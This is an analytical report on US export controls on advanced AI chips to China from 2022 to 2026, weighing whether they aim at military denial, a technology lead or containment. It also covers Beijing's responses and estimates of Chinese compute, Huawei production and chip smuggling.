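The export controls expanded to cover AI memory in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes. By then Sullivan was also defending tariffs on Chinese goods in strategic sectors and action against Chinese technology in cars. The memory controls closed a gap in an existing policy, while the tariffs were supposed to protect American and allied industries from cheap imports. The tariffs may well have slowed Chinese exporters, but a country can protect its own carmakers without caring how fast a rival's economy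 grows.

Sullivan's 2024 speech also listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

- Is the technology, or will it become, foundational to American national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hard to close, and where is it behind?
- Do competitors have immediate substitutes?
- How broad a coalition could support the control?

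The questions should keep technologies with ready substitutes out of the yard. But none of them concerns what China is doing with the technology, and "foundational" could cover many technologies. In 2022 Sullivan had called American leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative.

### What Raimondo and Estevez said about holding China back

Statements by Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, complicate both sides of this argument. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports her request in December 2023 for more money to enforce the controls, and quotes her in its headline. A year later, she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the $53 billion Congress had approved for American chip factories and research "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*).

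The second remark does not rule out containment, because Raimondo was talking about what controls could achieve and still wanted to win. She called them "speed bumps" and added, "The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them" (van Gerven 2025, *US Commerce Secretary*). Estevez reads her the same way. He says they both thought the controls would be effective only for a limited time, because China would spend heavily to get around them and some of that spending would work.

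These remarks suggest that officials did not expect to hold China back permanently. They are weaker evidence about whether officials wanted to, and a government that can only delay a rival may still value the delay for economic reasons.

### A lasting lead in one technology

Most of this evidence fits a narrower aim than containment. On this reading, the United States wants the largest and longest lead it can get in advanced computing, and accepts normal competition in most other areas. That aim has both military and economic motives, which would explain why officials switch so easily between the two.

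If the aim is to preserve the US technological lead, the policy would cover all of China, because civilian companies can close the gap just as arms makers can. It would not restrict goods such as washing machines. It would end at technological parity, as Estevez said, and Chinese promises about weapons would not end it sooner. This is not arms control, because the two sides do not share an interest in preserving one side's lead. It is also not general containment, because China could still grow rich in every other way.

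The slice of technology that Sullivan calls narrow could have broad economic effects. If AI comes to drive growth in manufacturing, medicine and research, a country short of AI chips will grow more slowly across the board. A lasting US lead in AI could then contain China's economy, whatever the officials who began the controls intended. They knew this was possible, since McGuire says they expected AI to become extremely powerful and saw great economic value in leading it.

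Even so, the controls' purpose may differ from their effect. A government that wanted only the lead might accept a way to reduce the effect on Chinese hospitals, while one intent on containment would refuse it. BIS has made at least one choice to limit the commercial effect. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing exempts recommender systems, one of the most profitable commercial uses of AI, which would be an odd exemption if the goal were to slow China's growth.

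### Selling restricted chips for a share of the money

The sales policy of 2025 and 2026, which began with the H20 chip, fits none of these aims well. BIS sent its letter restricting the H20 on 9 April 2025, the same day that Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent and shortly after Beijing put seven rare earths under export control. By July, Chinese licensing of rare earths was holding up factories around the world, and the administration had reversed its position on the chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that releasing the H20 was a concession in return for magnets. Rhodium Group points out that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had earlier told the Senate, after trade talks in London, that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

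In August the price became explicit, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. For the H200, a much stronger chip, the figure is 25 percent. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, describes how the two sides arrived at it. Trump asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 50 percent. Huang thought this too high and suggested 15. Trump decided on 25, and Huang accepted. Huang told this to lawmakers on 1 December 2026, under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). (Nvidia had by then reinstated him, as CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* reports.)

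The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. The roundabout route may have a legal purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale value, the government's share was:

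$2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million

Payment weakens the security rationale because it doesn't change what the chip can do. If an H200 can help the Chinese army pick targets, it can do so just as well after Nvidia has paid Washington. Taxing some harms, such as pollution, makes sense because the tax discourages the activity and helps pay for the damage. But nobody has claimed that 25 percent reflects the military risk of an H200. Trump and Huang haggled over the number, and nothing in Huang's account links it to an estimate of danger.

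The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if Washington asked for the same 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips. Once the government charges for permission to sell one restricted chip, officials will find it harder to persuade allies, or China, that it restricts the others for reasons no payment could override. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said of the H20 deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either".

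A fair defence against the charge is that a government might decide a chip is safe to sell and then, separately, decide to profit from the sale. The January 2026 rule sets conditions on volume, testing and military use, so money was not the only consideration. This defence would be more convincing if officials had explained what made the H200 safe. Its processing performance is more than three times the licensing threshold, and Estevez, who would not have allowed the sale, called it "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". McGuire notes that the administration's own AI action plan describes computing power as something to keep from adversaries.

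The sales don't support the containment argument either. A government set on slowing Chinese growth would not license nearly 580,000 H200s to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The deals look more like commerce and trade bargaining, using rules that an earlier administration wrote for another purpose.

### Dependence as a security aim

The administration replies that selling the chips also protects American security. Lutnick said the H20 decision was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. Nvidia's sales would take customers from Huawei, which would then lack the revenue and feedback it needs to improve. China's AI industry would keep using a product that Washington can withhold in a crisis, and Huawei would have less to offer the rest of the world.

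Sullivan's sliding scale followed American progress, so China could buy chips a couple of generations behind the best. The newer scale that Rhodium Group describes follows Huawei's progress instead. It revives an older rule of thumb in export control, that withholding what the buyer can get elsewhere does little good.

Rhodium Group thinks the dependence strategy would work only if the controls on chipmaking tools stayed in place, since Huawei could otherwise overcome its problems by improving its manufacturing. The US would therefore hold back China's chipmakers while supplying its AI developers, which is not free trade. It would still be seeking a lasting lead, but in chips more than in AI models, and would give up some of the lead that McGuire and Estevez cared about most.

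Estevez calls the argument "specious". He says that in one industry after another, China has learned a technology, undercut the market and then taken it over, so buying American chips would be a step toward replacing them. He also doubts that the chip is the part that matters. If a Chinese model runs on American hardware, he says, "it's a Chinese stack at that point".

Rhodium Group objects that the sliding scale gives Chinese developers more reason to support Huawei. In 2025 they had good reason to prefer Nvidia, because its software was mature and Huawei's was not. But they had also seen Washington cut off supplies several times, so they had reason to keep a second supplier in case it did so again. If each advance by Huawei persuades Washington to release a better Nvidia chip, supporting Huawei gets them both a stronger second supplier and better Nvidia chips. Huawei was reportedly working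 on software that would let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on its own, which would make switching easier.

Selling China chips to keep it dependent on American suppliers also works only if Beijing allows the purchases. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese approval to go further. Nvidia announced a halt to shipments that month without giving a reason, and said it had no current plans to resume them. The dependence argument is a real security argument, and Rhodium Group allows that the strategy might have worked before 2022. By late 2026, it required Beijing to accept the risk of relying on American chips, which the controls had taught it to avoid.

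### Six features compared

The table sets the three readings against features that anyone can check in the rules and the public record.

| Feature | What the record shows | Reading it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | All buyers in China, but only advanced chips, their memory and the means of making them | A lead in one technology |
| Stated goal | Military denial in the 2022 rule; the largest possible lead in speeches; dependence on American chips since 2025 | Mostly a lead in one technology |
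| Exit condition | Chinese parity, according to Estevez; no military concession | A lead in one technology; counts heavily against arms control |
| Price | 15 percent of H20 revenue, 25 percent on the H200 | None of the three; fits commerce and trade bargaining |
| Third countries | Licences to stop chips reaching China indirectly; pressure on buyers of Huawei's chips | The licences fit a lead or military denial; the pressure fits containment |
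| Civilian exemptions | Weaker chips, most gaming cards and recommender systems are exempt; hospitals and universities are not | A lead in one technology |

Some rows in the table are better evidence than others. Stated goals are the least reliable because officials choose their words for an audience, and Sullivan's boldest statement and his most careful denial came only seven months apart. Scope and exit condition are better evidence because they are harder to change. The table has no row for arms control. The H200 rule's ban on military users comes closest to it, but binds only sellers and customers.

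Future decisions would be better evidence of the policy's aim than officials' speeches. If Washington put biotechnology or clean energy under similar country-wide controls, the case for general containment would become much stronger. If it allowed Blackwell chips to be sold to China in exchange for 25 percent of the sales, it would be hard to keep arguing that the policy seeks the largest possible lead in any technology.

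## How Beijing reads the controls

Since October 2022, Chinese officials have described the chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development and dismissed the American security argument as an excuse. They have also made decisions that cost Chinese companies money, such as turning away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license. These decisions are better evidence of what Beijing believes than its press briefings, though they have more than one possible explanation.

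### Official statements, 2022 to 2026

On 8 October 2022, the day after BIS released the first chip rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the rule was an unlawful trade barrier. Washington replied that the WTO was not the right place to judge national security issues.

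In March 2023, Xi Jinping told private business delegates at China's annual political meetings that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Xi had usually avoided criticising the United States by name. He was talking about American policy in general, of which the chip controls were one part.

At their summit in California in November 2023, Xi complained to President Biden about export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and said that suppressing China's technology deprived its people of their right to development. He repeated the charge by telephone in April 2024 and warned that China would not "sit back and watch". When they met in Lima that November, he listed the right to development among China's four red lines, alongside Taiwan, and governments don't usually offer to bargain over their red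 lines.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after BIS extended the controls to Nvidia's modified chips. In it, China asked the major powers to be prudent with military AI and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Beijing therefore accepted that military AI needs international rules, but not that withholding technology was a way to provide them.

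The fullest official statement is the white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005, as Rust (2025) notes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. The government accuses "a handful of countries" of a "small yard with high fences" mentality, using Sullivan's slogan as a criticism. It says these countries are cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation".

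Beijing accepts non-proliferation in principle. In the same white paper, it cites its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. It wants these groups to keep to technical matters and not interfere with normal trade, and it prefers rules negotiated by all countries to lists drawn up by a few suppliers. On this view, the chip controls are a misuse of non-proliferation.

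On military AI, the State Council Information Office calls for human control of weapons and an international framework under the United Nations. It also wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". It proposes no ceiling on compute. The government promises not to join an AI arms race, but says it is equipping its forces with AI according to its defence needs.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected on 17 November 2026 to the new American rule on rented computing, saying it went against understandings the two governments had already reached. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with other countries. The commerce ministry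 threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Both ministries answered the security argument by saying that Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far. They objected to the breadth of the rule but did not address the evidence on whether the Chinese military uses rented American chips.

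### The UN campaign for "peaceful uses"

China took its case against export controls to the United Nations in October 2021, a year before the first chip rule but after Huawei had lost access to TSMC. It submitted a resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) lists 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

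According to the 2025 white paper, the resolution emphasises every state's "inalienable right" to the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. It also calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries.

The wording of China's resolution closely follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries have a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The resolution extends that right to technology in general. It leaves existing non-proliferation obligations intact, but no treaty obliges a country to forgo military AI, so countries would gain a right to trade in chips without promising anything in return.

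The committee approved the first version "narrowly", with 75 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. The full assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The assembly adopted a second version on 7 December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024. The third passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's 2024 record.

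China gained 27 votes in three years, while the number of votes against stayed the same. The gain matches the drop of 8 in abstentions plus the 19 additional countries that took part. The opponents, including the United States and most of its allies, have argued that the text sets up a false conflict between export controls and development. Some of China's supporters may also have reservations. In a separate committee vote on one paragraph of the 2024 text, only 87 countries supported keeping it, according to the United Nations report on the session.

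The assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In a Chinese-language dispatch by 万 and 曹 (2026), *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Guo said the large majority showed that abusing export controls and building a "sci-tech iron curtain" had no popular support. He linked the resolution directly to AI, saying that the technology's rapid progress was widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

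The resolution is not binding. As Mao Ning summarised it in November, it urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations (Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026)). The United States can easily reply that it has no obligation to sell anyone an H200. The campaign is more useful to Beijing politically. It presents the controls as a burden on all developing countries, although the strictest controls fall on China and a few others, and it does so in the forum where the United States would have to win support for any claim that it is practising arms control.

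### Scholars and strategists

Chinese scholars' views vary more than officials' do, although censorship limits what they can say. An idea older than the chip rules helps explain the official position. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) that Chinese strategists see technological backwardness as a security threat in its own right. The usual saying, that those who fall behind will take a beating, is a lesson from China's defeats by industrial powers in the nineteenth century.

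Li was writing about nuclear weapons, but his account, applied to chips, suggests that the American distinction between weakening China's military and weakening its economy may mean little in Beijing. If a country's safety depends on keeping up in technology, a policy designed to hold it back is hostile whatever the motive.

Scholars disagree about what China should do. In January 2022 Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, then headed by Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known experts on the United States, published a study of technological rivalry. It concluded that both countries would lose from separating their technology industries and that China would probably lose more. The study disappeared from the institute's website within days. Wei Shaojun, a chip specialist at Tsinghua and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, was more worried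 about dependence, and in September 2025 he urged Asian countries to stop relying on American AI chips.

It is hard to find Chinese sources that openly accept the American military rationale for the controls, but Chinese military writers agree with Washington that AI matters in war. They commonly treat algorithms and computing power as sources of combat strength, and China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon.

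Paul Triolo, an American consultant who advises companies on China, writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that many Chinese sources describe military-civil fusion as modelled on the way the United States and other developed countries organise defence production. This defence disputes that the policy is unusual or sinister, but it concedes that civilian technology reaches the armed forces. Triolo shares some of Beijing's scepticism, saying there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from advanced generative AI. That may be right, but the controls are meant to limit future capabilities, so it doesn't settle whether they are justified.

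Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, defends China's own export controls in almost the same words an American official could use to defend the chip controls. He told Global Times in November 2026 that China's controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

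### Whether Beijing distrusts arms control itself

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Beijing distrusts arms control as well as chip controls. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said Beijing believes Washington used arms control to make the Soviets lose the Cold War and still uses it to hold other countries back. He gave this as one reason Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith if the Biden administration had proposed managing AI together.

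Chinese history supports the second half of this claim better than the first. In 1963 Beijing denounced the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground as "a big fraud". China had not yet tested a bomb, and the treaty would have made it harder to catch up with states that had. But Beijing blamed Moscow as well as Washington, and saw the two as protecting a shared monopoly. China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

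China made a similar objection in July 2020, when the Trump administration wanted it to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would happily take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. SIPRI estimated at the time that the United States had 5,800 warheads and China 320. Fu was refusing a limit that might make China's nuclear inferiority permanent, and he knew Washington would not accept his condition.

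Chinese writers more often blame the Soviet collapse on the arms race, which drained the Soviet economy, than on arms control. A government that drew the lesson McGuire describes, that arms control destroyed the Soviet Union, would avoid limits of any kind. One that blamed the arms race might welcome limits that spared it the expense. The State Council Information Office repeatedly promises to stay out of arms races and says that China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties. It also insists that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals make deep cuts first.

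Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, disagreed with McGuire after visiting China. In Beijing and Hangzhou he met academics and company leaders who were debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions, and he found them more open to governance than McGuire's account implied. Neither man's evidence is conclusive, because McGuire had access to intelligence but was defending a decision he had helped to make, and the people Mallaby met do not decide Chinese policy.

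McGuire is probably right that Beijing distrusts American proposals for limits, but the Soviet explanation is weak. Beijing has consistently objected to limits that would freeze it in second place, and it would object to a compute ceiling set at each country's present level for the same reason.

### Chinese countermeasures

China responded slowly at first. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory company Micron, citing security grounds. In July it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard industrial materials. It added export licensing for seven rare earths in April 2025, during the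 tariff war.

The rules of October 2025 went much further. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Beijing put a similar 50 percent test into its own rules. It also claimed authority over goods made outside China in two ways:

- A foreign company would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For a machine worth $10 million, $10,000 of Chinese magnets would be enough.
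- It would also need a licence for certain materials and parts made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the ore came from elsewhere. This is China's version of the foreign direct product rule.

Beijing said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. It would review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the tools to make either, and any exports for research on AI with potential military uses. The chip thresholds closely resemble those BIS chose in 2022, and Chinese officials call the same concern about military AI a pretext when Americans raise it.

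China suspended the October rules after Trump and Xi reached a truce that autumn, and later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On the day it extended that suspension, it also renewed its suspensions of an export ban on 16 American organisations (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)) and of measures against 11 American organisations on its "unreliable entity list" (Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026)).

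| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for all US buyers | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | Left in place by the 2025 truce |
| Export ban on 16 US organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
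| Measures against 11 US organisations on the unreliable entity list | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Rules on rare earths in foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Triolo calls China's export control system a "mirror image" of the American one and says the chip controls forced Beijing to get serious about building it. He expects that China's commerce ministry will never license rare-earth magnets for American military use. All American missile guidance systems contain these magnets, and replacing the Chinese supply would take years.

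Beijing has suspended the controls that hit the American economy as a whole, for a few months at a time, in exchange for concessions, but has kept its ban on exports to military users. It evidently thinks that inputs to a rival's weapons are worth withholding even during a truce. This resembles the narrower American policy before 2022, which targeted only military users. Beijing might well say that this is a genuine security control. American officials would answer that military buyers in China are much harder to identify than American ones.

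Beijing has not always acted on its threats. In November 2026, the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures against the rule on rented computing. A week later, on 24 November, it extended the suspension of its metals ban, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Trade talks were still going on, and the two leaders had been due to meet in Shenzhen that month. Zhou called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

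### Turning away Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company. It asked Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way to track it or shut it down remotely. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts considered Nvidia's tracking technology mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

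The suspicion had some basis in American politics. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location verification on exported AI chips. The bill made the accusation easier to believe, though it doesn't show that the H20 had such a feature. It will also make China less likely to agree to any later monitoring of chips.

Officials then began discouraging purchases. In August they pressed Chinese technology companies to justify their H20 orders. The Financial Times reported that some senior officials were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips. Officials similarly resisted purchases of the H200 in 2026, and that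 November hundreds of thousands of the chips were still in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission.

China condemns the denial of chips and asks at the UN for the fullest possible exchange of technology, but its own officials hold shipments back when chips become available. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since China can claim a right to buy chips without being obliged to buy them. But the refusals show that Beijing doesn't simply want the pre-2022 trade back.

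Beijing probably discouraged H200 purchases mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers, since every order takes business away from Huawei and its competitors. Fear of another cut-off was also a reason to favor domestic chips. Beijing may also have been bargaining, since unsold chips give Nvidia a reason to lobby for looser American rules. The backdoor accusation served all of these aims, whether or not officials believed it.

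The refusals have not been total, since several large internet companies have reportedly obtained H200s. Beijing appears to be rationing foreign chips, allowing in enough to ease the worst shortages but too few to take most of the market from Huawei. The government has been willing to slow some of China's own AI companies for the sake of self-reliance.

### What officials say and what they believe

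China's set phrases are poor evidence of what Beijing believes or how seriously it takes a particular measure, because officials use them for nearly everything. In October 2026, when Washington banned American government agencies from using DeepSeek, the foreign ministry accused it of "overstretching" national security, although the ban denied China no technology. A month later the ministry made the same charge against the rule on rented computing.

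Xi's March 2023 speech is somewhat better evidence of Beijing's view than statements meant to lobby foreigners, because he was telling Chinese business leaders why their economy was in difficulty. But blaming Washington was also convenient after a year of lockdowns and weak growth.

Beijing's rationing of the H200 is more convincing evidence of how it reads the controls, because it sets back Chinese AI companies, whose leaders have complained openly about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Beijing would hardly accept this setback if it expected reliable American supply, or thought that better behaviour by its armed forces would secure it.

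Beijing has cooperated when Washington attached a clear condition to a restriction. In October 2022 BIS warned that Chinese companies would face tighter controls if their government kept blocking American checks on how they used imported goods. China began allowing more of these checks, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it could not verify. The chip rules contain no similar condition for easing them, so the fact that China has not proposed military assurances in return for chips is weak evidence that it would never give any.

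Sullivan and Raimondo also discussed American motives in public, so Chinese officials have little need to guess at them. Beijing very likely does believe that the controls are meant to keep China behind, and in advanced computing that belief is largely correct. Its claim that the military argument is only a pretext is less credible, because China itself bans dual-use exports to the American military and singled out military AI in its own rare-earth rules.

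## How far the controls have limited Chinese compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure covers chips that customers in China bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which together may supply almost half of the compute they use.

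### Estimates of the total

Researchers usually compare chips in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. This measure somewhat overstates the performance of Chinese chips because it ignores their weaker software.

Epoch AI's separate study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which it puts at about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. China's total would then be about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, or 8 to 9 percent of the world's stock.

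Two analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to include rented chips as well. One added up shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and cloud rentals and got about 2.7 million. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers beforehand, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck.

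The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP expected Chinese companies to have compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips at the end of 2026, with 24 percent of it rented abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips. These figures appear in a Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026).

| Estimate | What it includes | H100 equivalents | Share of world compute |
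| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million | Just over 5 percent |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.9 million | 8 to 9 percent |
| ChinaTalk | The same, plus rented chips | 2.7 to 2.8 million | About an eighth |
| IFP, end of 2026 (forecast) | The same, plus rented chips | 4.6 million | Not given |

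China's compute is growing quickly, but its share of the world total remains small. Nvidia alone will make about five times as much compute in 2026 as IFP expects all Chinese companies to have by the end of that year.

### What Huawei can make

In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips that year, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in compute is far wider:

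880,000 H100 equivalents ÷ 23 million H100 equivalents ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

Chris McGuire had reached almost the same figure in December 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he estimated Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He used assumptions he thought were very generous to Huawei, including production of 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. McGuire's sceptical conclusion has held up, but the public estimates of Huawei's production were much too low.

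David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a still lower estimate from IFP, that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. That comparison covers all American production, not just Nvidia's.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on low-precision arithmetic, which suits running models. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

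Huawei compares better on other measures. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, a measure that matters most for running finished models. Huawei's CloudMatrix also links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, linking many weak chips takes more power and better software.

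### Memory and machines

Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI breaks down its 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use slower memory of a type common in phones.
- 430,000 use South Korean HBM, either left over from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Only 16 percent of Huawei's chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 export restriction took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpile has therefore delayed the restriction's full effect by about two years.

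The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, it would make only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, partly because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly.

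By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors will limit its output almost as much as the memory shortage. SMIC, which makes the processors, cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. This costs more and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei used about 40 percent less silicon in the Ascend 950 than in its previous chip, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. TSMC reportedly made many of the previous chip's processors, despite the controls.

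### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. It used two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each is likely to sell, giving a median of about 700,000.

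The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 percent. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached the country. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites.

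Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips may not have been smuggled. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10 to 80 percent, which is why its range is so wide.

Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), infers from similar records that at least $11 billion of AI servers took such routes in 2026. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, but shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a price only AI servers reach.

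SemiAnalysis says, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the ratio of computing capacity to power in Epoch AI's January count of the world's chips, that would be roughly two million H100 equivalents, about twice IFP's estimate for smuggling. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and has published only part of it, so its figure is harder to check than Epoch AI's.

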